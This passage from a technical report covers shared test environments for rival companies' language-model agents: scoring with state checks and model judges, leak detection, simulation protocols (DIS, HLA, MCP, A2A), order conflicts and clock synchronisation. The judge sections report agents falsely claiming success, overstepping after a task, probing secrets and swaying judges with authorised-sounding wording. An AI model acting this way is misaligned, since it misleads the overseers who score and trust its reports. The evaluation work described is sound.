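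The operator needs a single definition of each term for scoring, but it doesn't have to impose that definition on the agents. Real companies use the same words differently. If the operator leaves each company's usage in its agent's instructions, the test can show whether the agents notice the mismatch and ask about it.

### Contracts, secrets and the live web

Suppose A's agent writes that it will take 60 units at $9 if they can arrive on Thursday. The seller's agent replies that Thursday works and that it will find a truck. Neither places an order through the connecting layer. In many legal systems an informal exchange like this can create a contract, but that may depend on the exact wording, the customs of the trade and the agents' authority. The simulated world has no attribute that records whether a contract exists.

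The operator could rule that only a formal order binds anyone. That makes the ground truth clear, but A would learn little about how its agent's casual promises might harm it elsewhere. The operator could instead ask a lawyer or a model to interpret the messages, and store the answer as an opinion separate from the state. However, *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges often missed agreement that an agent implied by carrying out a request without saying yes. A seller that starts loading the truck implies agreement in much the same way, so a model might miss that too.

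The best approach is probably to score formal orders and separately flag any exchange that the two sides later treat differently. If A's agent tells A that the parts are coming while the seller's agent sells them to B, the operator can report a costly misunderstanding without deciding who would win in court.

Leaks by implication are even harder to define. Suppose the seller will accept no less than $8 a unit. Its agent never states that figure, but it mentions that its costs are $7.60 and that company policy requires a margin of 40 cents. Searching the messages for the secret price would miss this leak. Zhao and Lin tested their automatic scorer on 68 constructed cases involving alternative routes of disclosure. The first version scored 54 correctly and a revised version scored 64, but the revised version could still miss disclosures made through scripts that the agent ran.

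An operator could instead measure what a counterparty can infer, though this idea is untested here. It would ask a separate model to estimate the seller's lowest price before and after reading the conversation. If the estimate narrowed from between $6 and $10 to between $7.90 and $8.10, the agent would have given away most of the secret. But all bargaining reveals something, since a seller that turns down $7 suggests its limit is higher. The seller and the operator would have to agree in advance how much narrowing counts as a leak, and the result would still depend on how well the model guessed.

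Facts on the live web change outside the operator's control, so two agents that look up the price of steel an hour apart may disagree and both be right. An agent in a simulation set in March could also find a price from the following June. *GroundEval* (2026) uses the term "state-invalid correct" for a right answer that an agent reached from evidence it should not have had, including information from the future.

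Operators can avoid much of this by serving copies of websites. Vijayvargiya and colleagues ran local versions of file-sharing, coding and issue-tracking sites, mainly to prevent real harm, but copies also let an operator set what every agent can see. If agents must use the live web, the operator can save each page when an agent reads it. The saved page shows what the agent saw, but the statements on it may still be false.

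### State checks and model judges

To score a run, an operator must choose which evidence to examine and whether code or a model examines it. Usually, code checks the final state and a model reads the transcript, though a model can also inspect the state.

*EnvScaler* (2026) shows how a state check works. It breaks a task into K conditions and writes a small function f for each one, which returns true or false when applied to the final state S:

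score = (number of functions for which f(S) is true) / K

For A, the conditions might be that it has 60 units at its dock, received them by the deadline, stayed within budget, and has no duplicate orders. If A meets every condition except the deadline, it scores 3/4. The method accepts any route to the goal, which is useful when agents can negotiate in many ways.

Checks of this kind can be more accurate than a model judge. On 120 computer tasks that people had also graded, the hard-coded checks in *OpenComputer* (2026) matched the human verdict on 113, while a model judge that worked from the agent's actions and screenshots matched it on 95. Advani tested five judge models with five kinds of prompt on the customer-service runs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 at telling false claims of success from real ones, because confident closing messages misled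 them. Newer models may judge better, but a judge that sees only a conversation still cannot verify some claims.

Scoring code fails when an agent does something the programmer did not expect. Zhao and Lin tested their scorer on 284 constructed cases, and the first version got only 178 right. It did worst on cases where an agent finished its task properly and then overstepped, getting 4 of 47 right. The revised version got 266 right overall, including 41 of those 47. An operator should therefore test its checks on awkward cases before using them for scoring.

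The final state also leaves out failed attempts and improper methods. If A's agent tried to read the seller's secret price and failed, the stock and balances would look normal. If it succeeded, A might appear to have negotiated well. To catch such conduct, Vijayvargiya and colleagues combined final-state scripts with a model judge that read the agents' reasoning and actions. Depending on the agent's model, the judge rated between 6% and 15% of tasks as safe when the script had found actual harm. The judge was also too lenient overall. In a sample of 100 runs, human annotators rated 72% unsafe and the judge 36%, partly because it treated minor tool errors as a failure to reach the risky part of the task.

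*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared two judges that used the same model and definition of harm and differed only in the evidence they were given. Across 127 cases of real harm, a judge that read the transcript caught 60%, and one that inspected the state with read-only tools caught 78%. Counting a case as harmful if either judge flagged it raised the figure to 86%. The state judge missed cases where an agent had obeyed a harmful instruction without changing anything. It also missed a deletion, because it could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. Saving the starting state for comparison can fix the deletion problem.

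Giving one judge both the transcript and the state worked less well than combining two separate verdicts, although the difference in harms caught was small. The judge with both did less checking of its own once it had an account of what happened, making about half as many tool calls on the same 150 runs as the judge given only the state. Some results also suggested that wording that presented an action as authorised could sway the transcript judge, but the sample was too small to be sure. This risk is greater in a shared environment, where every participant wants a good score and has an agent writing part of the transcript.

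*Agent World Model* (2026) reports better results from a combined judge. It compared three ways of rewarding agents in training, and the best used a model that received the agent's actions and a summary of the database changes. The results may differ because this judge received the state changes automatically, while the one that Setia and colleagues tested had to look for them.

For the made-up market, code should check the rules that can be stated exactly, such as that the seller never sells more than 100 units and that every payment leaves one account and enters another. A model should check the negotiations for threats, deception and attempted misconduct, using the relevant state changes as context. The operator should keep the two verdicts separate and send disagreements to a person. Human review matters because wider coverage also brings more false alarms, and in a test between companies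 each one would be an accusation against a named participant. When Setia and colleagues combined their two judges, the number of harmless runs flagged rose from 6 to 15 out of 86.

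## Protocols for sharing state

When buyer A takes 60 of the seller's 100 units, the operator has to send the new stock count to the agents that depend on it and stop buyer B from buying units that are already gone. Military simulator networks have distributed state updates since the 1980s, and databases have standard methods for preventing conflicting changes. Today's protocols for connecting language-model agents mostly carry requests and messages, so whoever builds a shared environment has to add both functions.

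### From SIMNET to DIS and HLA

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran SIMNET (short for "simulator networking") from 1983 to 1990. The project connected simulators so that crews at different sites could train on the same virtual battlefield. Its builders used cheap general-purpose computers and did not aim for exact models of each vehicle. SISO attributes SIMNET's training value to the hundreds of people who could play at once, since every crew faced intelligent opponents in real time.

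SIMNET's messages became the basis of DIS, a standard since 1993. The first version defined 10 kinds of message. More ambitious exercises needed others, such as messages for radar jamming, and by 1998 there were 67. HLA dates from the mid-1990s. *Distributed Simulation Systems* (Fujimoto, 2003) explains that the US Department of Defense assumed no single simulation could serve all its purposes, and wanted a cheaper way to combine the ones it had. DIS is for simulated vehicles that interact in real time, while HLA can also link simulations that run faster or slower than real time.

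Fujimoto considered DIS already replaced in 2003, but engineers still use both DIS and HLA. The current version of HLA, HLA 4, came out in August 2025. SISO lists better security and readiness for cloud computing among its improvements. The latest published version of DIS is version 7, from 2012. IEEE, the engineering body that publishes both standards, made it inactive in March 2023 under a rule for standards that go ten years without a revision. IEEE authorised a project to revise it in June 2021, and that project is still open. Call and Lewandowski (2025) tried out the draft of version 8 in a US Air Force research system, and report in *Integrating DIS V8, Challenges and Opportunities* that it breaks compatibility with every earlier version.

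### How DIS works

Suppose the carrier's truck takes part in a DIS exercise. The carrier's simulator holds the truck's true state and broadcasts a state message with the truck's identifier, type, position, velocity and orientation. Each of the other simulators uses the message to build its own copy of the truck's state. According to SISO, these messages make up over 70% of the traffic in some exercises, so DIS has a method for sending fewer of them.

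The method is called dead reckoning, after the way sailors estimate a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. In the simplest form, a receiver calculates

P₁ = P₀ + V₀ × t

where P₀ and V₀ are the position and velocity in the last message, and t is the time since then. The carrier's simulator runs the same calculation for its own truck, next to its exact model, so it can work out how wrong everyone else's copies are. When the error reaches an agreed threshold, it sends a new message.

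Say the threshold is 1 metre, and the truck is moving at 20 m/s when it starts to brake at 2 m/s². The receivers still have it moving at 20 m/s. After t seconds, their error in metres is

½ × 2 × t² = t²

which reaches 1 metre after 1 second, so an update is due then. The new message gives a speed of 18 m/s, which goes wrong at the same rate, and the next update is due a second later. The truck takes 10 seconds to stop and needs 10 updates. A simulator that sent the position 30 times a second would have needed 300.

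Receivers do better if the message also includes the acceleration, A₀:

P₁ = P₀ + V₀ × t + ½ × A₀ × t²

With this formula, the first update, one second into the braking, keeps every copy exact until the truck stops. The copies then start to roll backwards because the formula keeps applying the deceleration, and the carrier's simulator has to correct them a second later.

Ryan and Oliver's *Modelling of Dead Reckoning and Heartbeat Update Mechanisms in Distributed Interactive Simulation* models the difference for an aircraft circling at 200 m/s, 5 km from the centre, with a threshold of 1 metre. One lap takes 314 messages if receivers use velocity alone, but only 58 if they also use acceleration. The truck's formula predicts the first figure. The aircraft accelerates towards the centre at 200²/5,000 = 8 m/s², so the error reaches 1 metre every half second, and a lap takes 157 seconds. The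 model's message rates usually agreed with those of a commercial simulation program to within about 3%, though on this circle the program sent 1.8 messages a second instead of the predicted 2.

They also found that the standard is ambiguous about whether the threshold applies to each direction separately or to the total distance. A copy that is 0.9 metres off in all three directions is within a 1-metre threshold on the first reading, but exceeds it on the second because the total distance is 1.56 metres. Two companies could both follow the standard and disagree about whether an update was due.

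A truck that drives straight at a steady speed never crosses the threshold, so without other messages, receivers couldn't tell whether its simulator had crashed. DIS senders therefore repeat the state message even when nothing has changed, by default every 5 seconds. These repeats are called heartbeats. Receivers remove an entity if they get no message about it for 12 seconds, so losing one heartbeat does no harm, but losing two in a row makes the truck disappear. Heartbeats also let a simulator that joins late build its copies of the entities.

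In version 7 of DIS, each state message contains the entity's complete state, so a receiver can rebuild its copy from any one of them. A market operator would be wise to do the same. If the message "stock: 40" gets lost, the next repeat corrects the reader's figure, whereas losing "stock down by 60" leaves it wrong. Version 8 lets senders omit unchanged details to save bandwidth, but Call and Lewandowski point out that a receiver may then lack the full state for up to two heartbeat periods.

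### How HLA works

In HLA, each member simulation is a federate, and the group is a federation. A federate can also be a data collector, a viewer or a link to real equipment. Federates exchange data through the run-time infrastructure (RTI) rather than directly. Fujimoto compares the RTI to a distributed operating system. The standard defines the interface between a federate and the RTI but not how the RTI works inside, so several vendors sell their own.

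Before a run, the federation agrees on an object model, a document that lists everything more than one federate can see. It separates objects, which persist and have attributes, from interactions, which happen once. In the made-up market, a consignment would be an object with a location and a price, and an order would be an interaction.

Each federate then declares which data it will publish and which it subscribes to. The carrier's simulation might publish the consignment's location, and A's might subscribe to it. When the carrier's simulation first registers a consignment, the RTI notifies the subscribers that it exists. Each time the location changes, the carrier's simulation sends the new value to the RTI once, and the RTI delivers it to every subscriber, so the carrier doesn't need to know who they are. Subscribers can also limit their subscriptions, for example to consignments within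 50 km.

This is more selective than a DIS broadcast, but subscriptions are mainly a way to cut traffic. The basic idea doesn't prevent B's simulation from subscribing to the price A paid, so an operator would have to decide what each participant may subscribe to and enforce those limits.

The RTI also transfers ownership of attributes, such as the consignment's location when it passes from the seller to the carrier. If the seller's simulation offers the attribute, the RTI looks for a federate to take it over. HLA also lets a federate give up an attribute unconditionally, even if there is no new owner. That would be risky in a market, because no federate could then record where the goods were.

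Under HLA's rules, all object data stays in the federates, and the RTI only passes it on. To provide one trusted stock count in a market that used HLA, the operator would need to join as a federate and own that attribute.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Dead reckoning is the part of DIS that carries over least well. It works because a truck moves continuously, so its recent motion is a good guide to where it is now. A stock count can stay at 100 all morning and then drop to 40 in an instant, and no formula based on its last value will predict that. The same is true of prices, contracts and permissions. Dead reckoning could still help with the few things in a market that move continuously, such as trucks.

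Language-model agents also act too rarely for traffic to be much of a problem. If four agents each call a tool every five seconds, the operator receives 48 calls a minute and can answer each one with the current state. DIS accepts small errors between updates, such as a truck being a metre out of place, which doesn't stop it from arriving. Small errors are less acceptable here because an agent can sell goods that don't exist if a stock count is briefly wrong.

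Thresholds could be useful because each notice takes up room in an agent's working memory and costs money to process. An operator could notify a buyer's agent only when the price has moved by more than, say, 2% since the last notice, as long as the agent can always ask for the exact price.

Heartbeats and time-outs carry over, but the harness (the ordinary software around the model) should send the heartbeat so that the operator can distinguish a slow agent from a crashed one. An agent may think for several minutes before it acts, so a 12-second limit on silence would otherwise remove agents that are working normally.

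Publishing and subscribing suit agents well, since a buyer that subscribes to a listing doesn't have to keep checking it. But the agent may not have read an update that was delivered. If the update arrives while the model is composing an order, the harness may hold it until the next step, and the order will be based on the old listing. The operator's log should therefore record when the harness passed each update to the model, if the participant is willing to report it. Even if updates arrived instantly, two agents could still order the same goods. Preventing that requires checking availability when each order is placed.

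### How to avoid selling 130 units out of 100

Suppose both buyers' agents read the stock as 100. A's agent orders 60 and B's orders 70. In a badly designed market, each agent's software subtracts its own order from the 100 it read and writes the result back. A's software writes 40, then B's writes 30. The record now shows 30 units left, although the seller has sold 130 and has none. Programmers call this a lost update because the second write overwrote the first.

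HLA's rule that only one federate may update an attribute stops the buyers from overwriting each other, but the seller's simulation can still sell 130 units if it owns the stock count and accepts both orders without checking.

One remedy from database design is to give each entity a version number that goes up with every change. An order must include the version number its sender read, and the environment rejects the order if that number is out of date.

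| Step | Result | Stock | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents read the listing | | 100 | 7 |
| A orders 60, quoting version 7 | Accepted | 40 | 8 |
| B orders 70, quoting version 7 | Refused, because the current version is 8 | 40 | 8 |
| B reads the listing again and orders 40, quoting version 8 | Accepted | 0 | 9 |

The environment must compare the versions and change the stock in one indivisible step. Otherwise, both orders could pass the comparison before either changes the stock.

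The other common remedy is an atomic transaction, a group of changes that either all happen or all fail. For a purchase, the environment checks that enough stock remains, subtracts the units, takes the payment and creates the consignment, and it processes no other order until it has finished. A's order goes through, but B's fails at the first check because it is for 70 units and only 40 remain, so B is not charged.

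The two methods treat some orders differently. If B had ordered only 30 units, the transaction would have accepted the order, while the version check would have refused it unnecessarily. But if the seller had raised the price from $9 to $11 in the meantime, a transaction that checked only the stock would have charged B a price its agent had never seen. A version check on the whole listing would have detected the price change.

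Version checks also disadvantage slow agents. If purchases arrive at random, once every 10 seconds on average, an agent that takes 30 seconds to decide has only a 5% chance (e⁻³) of finding the listing unchanged. Its orders could be refused repeatedly while plenty of stock remained. For a busy market, the best design is probably a transaction in which the buyer states its own conditions, such as "70 units at no more than $9 each, or nothing". The order could still include the version the agent read, so that the operator can later identify decisions based on old information.

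Each order also needs its own identifier. If A's agent orders 20 units and the reply gets lost, its software may send the order again. Using transactions would not prevent the duplicate, since there is enough stock for 40 units. With an identifier, the environment can recognise the repeat and return the original result.

These protections should cover only the simulated world's bookkeeping. The environment has to prevent more than 100 units from leaving the warehouse, but the seller's agent must remain free to promise 130 in its messages, because overpromising is one of the failures a joint test should reveal.

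### How agents connect today

Agents reach most tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An agent's software requests a list of tools from a server, then calls one by name with arguments, such as a quantity and a price. Earlier versions of MCP opened a session first, which tied a client to one copy of the server. The latest version, from July 2026, drops sessions and makes every call self-contained so that any copy can handle any call (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

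A server that needs to keep state between calls now issues a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. In the Model Context Protocol project's example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns its identifier, and the model includes that identifier when it adds an item. Models can also pass these identifiers to one another. If A and B are competitors and A's agent carelessly sends its basket identifier to B, the server should still prevent B's agent from opening the basket.

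The basket and the stock are both on the server. MCP doesn't define what should happen when two agents change the same data, so an operator has to build a version check or a transaction behind the tool. The order tool could take the version number as an argument, which MCP would carry like any other.

Some MCP features can help or hurt, depending on how the operator uses them. A server can state how long the data it returns stays fresh and whether different users may share a stored copy. If the operator marked the stock count as fresh for a minute, agents would be more likely to make the mistake B's agent made. A server can also reply to a call with a question, so it could respond to B's order for 70 by offering the remaining 40. B's software then repeats the call with the answer attached. The server must check the stock again when it receives this call, unless the operator has chosen to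 hold the units for B.

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, is for agents that deal with other agents. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, explains that the design treats the other agent as opaque, so its tools, memory, model and plans are hidden. That fits the made-up market, where the seller won't reveal its agent's instructions. The seller would publish an agent card, a small file that lists what its agent can do and where to reach it. A's agent reads the card and sends a message asking for 60 units by Thursday. The seller's agent opens a task, which moves through states such as "submitted", "working" and "input required" until it completes or fails. The seller's agent returns any product of the task, such as a written quotation, as an artifact.

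Both sides can follow the task's status, but the seller's agent reports it and can mark a delivery as completed while the goods are still in the warehouse. The operator shouldn't treat A2A's record of a task as the ground truth.

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes the two protocols as complementary, with A2A linking agents across organisations and MCP linking an agent to internal tools and data. A shared environment would use MCP a little differently, because the operator would run the server and rival companies' agents would call it. It would also need to keep A2A messages from bypassing the operator, since a direct conversation between A and the seller would not appear in the event record. The operator could prevent this by publishing the agent cards itself, with addresses that lead to a relay.

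*CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentBeats as a platform where each benchmark becomes a judge agent that assesses other agents over A2A and MCP. The platform covers more than 250 benchmarks in 17 domains, including some for multiple agents. A company doesn't have to rebuild its agent for each test if the agent supports both protocols. Of the systems for language-model agents described here, AgentBeats comes closest to letting four organisations enter their own agents. But the protocols only connect the agents to the test. The judge agent's builder has to provide an environment to hold any stock count or bank balance.

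Lacoste and colleagues propose CUBE, a common interface for benchmarks. It combines MCP's tool calls with commands from Gym, an older interface for training agents by trial and error. The Gym commands reset a task to its starting state, evaluate the current state and close the task. Further commands list the available tasks, start one with a chosen random seed, and report on those that are running. CUBE therefore controls when a simulated world starts, resets and closes, which MCP and A2A don't. Several agents can join the same task, but the benchmark has to coordinate their turns and the changes they make. When CUBE was proposed in March 2026, nine benchmarks used it.

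| | What it carries | What it does about shared state |
|---|---|---|
| DIS | Broadcasts of states and events | Keeps copies close to the original; each simulator decides what happens to its own entities |
| HLA | Updates and events, sent to subscribers | Controls who may update each attribute; the values stay in the member simulations |
| MCP | Tool calls and their results | Leaves it to the server behind the tools |
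| A2A | Messages, tasks and results between agents | Tracks the status of each task, as reported by the agent doing it |
| AgentBeats | Assessments over A2A and MCP | Leaves it to the builder of each assessment |
| CUBE | Tool calls, plus commands to start, reset and score a task | Starts and resets the world; leaves conflicting changes to the benchmark |

An operator could combine MCP for actions, A2A through a relay for negotiation, and CUBE's commands for starting and resetting the market. The operator would still have to write the rule that refuses B's order. That rule takes little programming, but it affects the result more than the choice of message format does.

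### One protocol or many adapters

An operator can require every participant to use the same protocol, or it can accept whatever their agents use and translate with adapters. The usual argument for a single protocol is that it needs fewer connections. Connecting 10 kinds of agent to 6 environments takes up to 10 × 6 = 60 adapters, but with a common protocol each agent and each environment needs only one connection, 16 in all. Lacoste and colleagues make this argument for CUBE, the standard they are promoting, and add that adapters need extra maintenance and can fail in new ways. They concede that CUBE's design is debatable and that having a common standard matters more than choosing theirs.

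If there is only one shared market, 10 kinds of agent need 10 connections with or without a common protocol. A common protocol reduces the number of connections only when several operators run environments and companies want to enter them all.

The better reason to limit adapters is that they can change a test's result. Suppose B's agent wasn't designed to include a version number in its orders, and an adapter adds the current one just before sending each order. If the agent read version 7 of a listing and the listing then changed to version 8, the order would be marked version 8 and pass the check. The check would no longer catch orders based on outdated listings, and the event record would be wrong. The adapter should instead attach the version it last showed the agent.

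An adapter also can't supply information that its source lacks. Call and Lewandowski built a gateway that translates between versions 7 and 8 of DIS. It converts everything that version 7 can express, and its first form cut network use by 25%. But version 8 can carry more detailed radar and infrared data, and the gateway can't add those details for an old simulator that never modelled them. The two versions also store the bytes of a number in opposite orders, which Call and Lewandowski found to be an easy source of bugs.

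A mandatory protocol also has drawbacks. Companies may have to test their agents with a different protocol from the one the agents use at work. If A's agent normally deals with suppliers by email, a version rebuilt around A2A could avoid misunderstandings that the real one would have. Protocols for agents also change quickly. By August 2026, Ghumare considered almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A, including an earlier article by Ghumare, wrong in its details. The maintainers of both protocols have tried to make such changes easier to handle. An A2A agent can offer the old and new versions side by side, and the Model Context Protocol project now promises at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature.

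Agreeing on a standard may not be enough. Companies that had each complied with HLA could still find that their simulations didn't connect, because until HLA 4 the standard specified how a simulation called the RTI but not the format of the data on the network. All members of a federation therefore had to use the same vendor's RTI, and usually the same version of it.

For a market like this one, the operator should enforce a few core requirements and be flexible about the rest. Every order should reach the environment as a tool call with an order number, the buyer's conditions and the version the agent read, and every message should pass through the relay. A company could use an adapter to meet these requirements, but it should enter the adapter as part of its agent and disclose what the adapter does. If the adapter checks the stock before each order and the deployed agent has no such check,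 the company will learn how well the adapter works but little about its agent.

The operator also needs to test the connections before the agents use them. Lacoste and colleagues require every CUBE benchmark to include a scripted agent guaranteed to solve a sample task, so anyone can check the benchmark without paying for a language model. They also check that separate tasks running at the same time don't affect each other. A shared market also needs a test of agents acting within the same task. For example, two scripted buyers could both read the stock as 100 units, then one could order 60 and the other 70 through the participants' own adapters. The market isn't ready if the environment accepts both orders, or refuses the second without giving the buyer a reason.

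## Latency, the order of events and synchronisation

If both buyers want the last 40 units, the market sells them to whichever order comes first. The operator therefore has to define "first", which is difficult because B's agent may have decided sooner but sent its order over a slower network, and the two companies' clocks may differ. Latency, the delay between an event and the moment another participant can observe it, is also much longer and less predictable for language-model agents than for the vehicle simulators that DIS and HLA connect. The synchronisation methods developed for those simulators still apply, but they work best if the operator builds a short delay into the market's rules.

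### Where the delay comes from

When the seller changes its price, the new price has to cross the network to A's agent. The agent's request to its model may then wait in a queue at the company that runs the model. The model reads its input and writes an answer one token at a time, and the agent may call several tools before it places an order.

*Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) splits the model's part of the delay into the wait for the first token and the time to write the rest:

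inference time = time to first token + (tokens written / tokens per second)

If a model takes half a second to produce its first token and then writes 80 tokens a second, a reply of 300 tokens takes about 4 seconds and one of 3,000 tokens takes about 38. A model that writes each token faster can therefore take longer to answer. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, wrote each token faster than the larger Qwen2.5-72B but took longer overall because it wrote many more tokens.

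*Held While Waiting* (2026) timed 50 calls to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 over a connection with a round trip of about 200 milliseconds. The median call took 4.23 seconds, so the network accounted for only about 5% of it. Harder tasks take longer. In *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026), which used OpenAI's models, the median call took between 6.4 and 22 seconds depending on the task, and for the slowest task, one call in twenty took about 49 seconds or more.

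Queueing time depends on how busy the servers are. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) found that generating tokens accounted for 60% to 98% of the delay when the servers had capacity to spare. At the highest request rate it tested, queueing accounted for up to 69%. A shared environment could create its own queue if it woke hundreds of agents at the same moment and most of them used the same provider.

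Tool calls are usually quick but occasionally very slow. In *SPORK* (2026), the median tool call on BrowseComp, a test of web research, took 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% took 70 seconds or more. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) attributes 13% to 48% of agents' total delay to tools, depending on the task and the harness, and up to 9% to the harness itself. The operator of the made-up market runs the tools for stock and orders, so it can keep those fast. It can't control how long an agent takes to look up the price of steel outside the market, which could be a minute.

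### How much delay DIS allows

DIS limits message delay according to how closely the simulated vehicles interact. A message may take at most 100 milliseconds between simulators of tightly coupled vehicles, which must respond immediately to everything the others do, such as tanks making rapid manoeuvres in close formation. The limit is 300 milliseconds for loosely coupled vehicles, such as two tanks five miles apart, which need not respond so quickly. *A Demonstration of Delay and Constructive Modeling Effects in Distributed Interactive Simulation* (Doyal, Penry and colleagues, 1998) cites these limits from the DIS communication standard. IEEE (2015) did not list them among the principal changes when it revised that standard.

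The same two figures appear in an early draft, the Institute for Simulation and Training's *Communication Architecture for Distributed Interactive Simulation (CADIS)* (1992), which explains where they came from. Experience with flight simulators suggested that people cannot notice differences of less than 100 milliseconds, and that pilots start to compensate for the lag at about 300 milliseconds, which can make the aircraft oscillate. The draft says that little good research existed. It divides the 100 milliseconds into 10 for each of the two simulators and 80 for everything between them, including any encryption.

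A network delay of only 100 milliseconds can invalidate a test. Doyal and colleagues had eight pilots fly a simulated F-16 against a surface-to-air missile that ran on another simulator. The missile destroyed the aircraft in 73% of the trials they analysed with no added delay, but in none with 100 milliseconds added. It exploded exactly where its own simulator placed the aircraft, but the aircraft had moved by the time its simulator received the message. The average miss grew from 30 metres to 86, and only an explosion within 35 metres counted as a kill. Anyone who relied on the delayed trials would have rejected an effective missile. The simulators also did not use the time stamps on messages and treated every position as current when it arrived. Doyal and colleagues call this the worst case, but also the usual practice at the time.

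A language-model agent exceeds these limits many times over with a single model call. But the limits reflect human reflexes and fast vehicles, and neither matters much in a parts market. There, delay causes trouble if the shared state changes before an agent can act on what it read. At the rate of purchases in the earlier example, one every 10 seconds on average, the chance of at least one within d seconds is

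1 − e^(−d/10)

This comes to 1% for a network delay of 100 milliseconds and 34% for a model call of 4.2 seconds. A faster network would therefore prevent very few outdated orders.

Network delay can still decide a close race. Suppose buyer A sends its order anywhere from five seconds before buyer B to five seconds after, with every gap equally likely. If B's orders reach the operator's server 100 milliseconds faster because its office is closer, this changes the winner in only 1% of races. The operator could tolerate this in most tests of language-model agents, but not if some participants entered simple pricing programs that respond within milliseconds.

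### Seeing an effect before its cause

Messages between different pairs of participants can also arrive out of order. *HLA Time Management and DIS*, by Fujimoto and Weatherly, gives an example with three simulators. The first fires a missile and announces the launch to the other two. The second works out that it has lost a vehicle and announces that. If the launch message to the third simulator is slow, it arrives after the message about the destroyed vehicle.

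This also happened in an exercise that one member of Doyal's team watched. Patriot missiles launched in time to intercept incoming ballistic missiles, but the operators of the ballistic missiles saw the Patriots launch only well after their own missiles had hit their targets, so the two sides saw different results.

In the made-up market, suppose the seller's agent tells A and the carrier that 60 units are ready, and A's agent then asks the carrier to collect them. If A's message reaches the carrier before the seller's, the carrier's agent will have no record of the goods. It may refuse the request or report A for attempted fraud. A tester who looked only at the carrier's reply would blame the carrier's agent for a fault in the network.

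A single relay can prevent this by passing messages to each participant in the order the relay received them. The problem returns if participants connect directly or if the operator runs several relays in different regions.

### Why clocks disagree

Sorting messages by the time each sender stamps on them can still put them in the wrong order, because the clocks in different computers run at slightly different speeds. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts in a million gains about 1.7 seconds a day.

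Computers correct their clocks by asking a time server, but the reply is out of date when it arrives, so the software has to estimate the delay. The usual method assumes that the request and the reply took equally long. If the request took 150 milliseconds and the reply took 50, the corrected clock is 50 milliseconds wrong. Doyal and colleagues recommend satellite navigation signals, which can keep clocks within about 2 microseconds of the correct time, though every participant would need the equipment.

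Better clocks do not stop participants from falsifying time stamps. Nobody gains much by doing so in a military exercise, but in a market B could date its order two seconds early to beat A. The operator should therefore use its own clock to record when each order arrives, and treat the sender's time stamp as an unverified claim.

### Ordering events without a common clock

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed in 1978 that participants can establish much of the order of events without knowing the time. His method uses a relation called "happens before", which has three rules. If one participant does two things, the earlier happens before the later. Sending a message happens before receiving it. And if X happens before Y and Y happens before Z, then X happens before Z.

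To track this relation, each participant keeps a counter, known as a logical clock. The participant adds 1 to its counter for each event and attaches the result to any message it sends. When it receives a message, it raises its counter to the number on the message if that number is higher, then adds 1. Suppose the counters of the seller, A and the carrier start at 4, 2 and 1.

| Event | Calculation | Counter afterwards |
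|---|---|---|
| The seller tells A and the carrier that the units are ready | 4 + 1 | Seller: 5 |
| A receives the seller's message | max(2, 5) + 1 | A: 6 |
| A asks the carrier to collect the units | 6 + 1 | A: 7 |
| The carrier receives A's request | max(1, 7) + 1 | Carrier: 8 |
| The carrier receives the seller's message | max(8, 5) + 1 | Carrier: 9 |

The carrier received the two messages in the wrong order. A cause always has a lower number than its effect, so A's request, numbered 7, could not have caused the seller's announcement, numbered 5.

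When the carrier receives A's request, numbered 7, it cannot tell from the number alone that the seller's message, numbered 5, is still on its way. A's request must also list the earlier messages it depends on, so that the carrier's software can hold the request until the seller's message arrives. Fujimoto and Weatherly describe an early design for HLA that offered such a service, called causal ordering.

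Logical clocks are much less useful for deciding who gets the last 40 units. If A and B order independently, neither order causally precedes the other, and the counters mostly reflect how many messages each company has exchanged. B's order might be numbered 3 and A's 9 even though B ordered an hour later. A rule that favoured the lower number would favour companies that exchange fewer messages, and a company could cheat by reporting a low count.

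Causal ordering also misses causes outside the network. In Fujimoto and Weatherly's example, commanders have planned for one unit to attack after another creates a diversion. The two units exchange no messages during the exercise, so causal ordering allows news of the attack to arrive before news of the diversion. The same could happen in the market if staff at two companies agreed a sequence of orders by phone.

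### Waiting until it is safe

Recording when orders arrive shows clearly which agent was first, but it lets network and server speed affect the result. An operator may prefer to sequence events by simulation time, for example by counting every step as two simulated seconds, however long the agent's model took.

Suppose the seller's software holds an order from B dated 11.2 seconds. A's agent may still be working on an order dated 11.0, so the software needs a way to tell whether it can process B's order yet. Fujimoto calls deciding this the essence of the synchronisation problem.

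Conservative synchronisation solves it by processing an event only when nothing earlier can still arrive. Each participant declares a lookahead, which is a guarantee that it will send no event dated sooner than a stated interval ahead of its current simulation time. The seller can then safely process every event dated before

the minimum, over the other participants, of (current time + lookahead)

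Suppose only A and B can send events to the seller. A is at 10.0 seconds with a lookahead of 2.0, so nothing new from A can be dated before 12.0. B is at 11.0 with a lookahead of 0.5, so nothing new from B can be dated before 11.5. The seller can therefore process events dated before 11.5 seconds, including B's order at 11.2. B sets the limit, even though A is further behind, because B's lookahead is shorter.

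Messages still in transit also limit which events the seller can process. If B had sent another order, dated 11.3, that had not yet arrived, the seller could process only events dated before 11.3. Participants also need a rule for ordering events with the same date.

In the earliest methods, participants sent their guarantees in "null messages", which carry a time but no event. This can take many messages. Fujimoto gives the example of two simulations that have both reached time 100, with a lookahead of 1 and no event due until 200. They exchange about a hundred messages, for 101, 102, 103 and so on, before they can process the next event. Later methods also share the time of each simulation's next event, so both can jump straight to 200.

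An ordinary simulation can look up its next event in a schedule, but it usually can't look up a language-model agent's next action, because the agent decides what to do only after thinking. The agent's harness could, however, guarantee that the agent will do nothing until Monday at 09:00 unless a message arrives, which would let the simulation skip a quiet weekend in one jump.

### How HLA manages time

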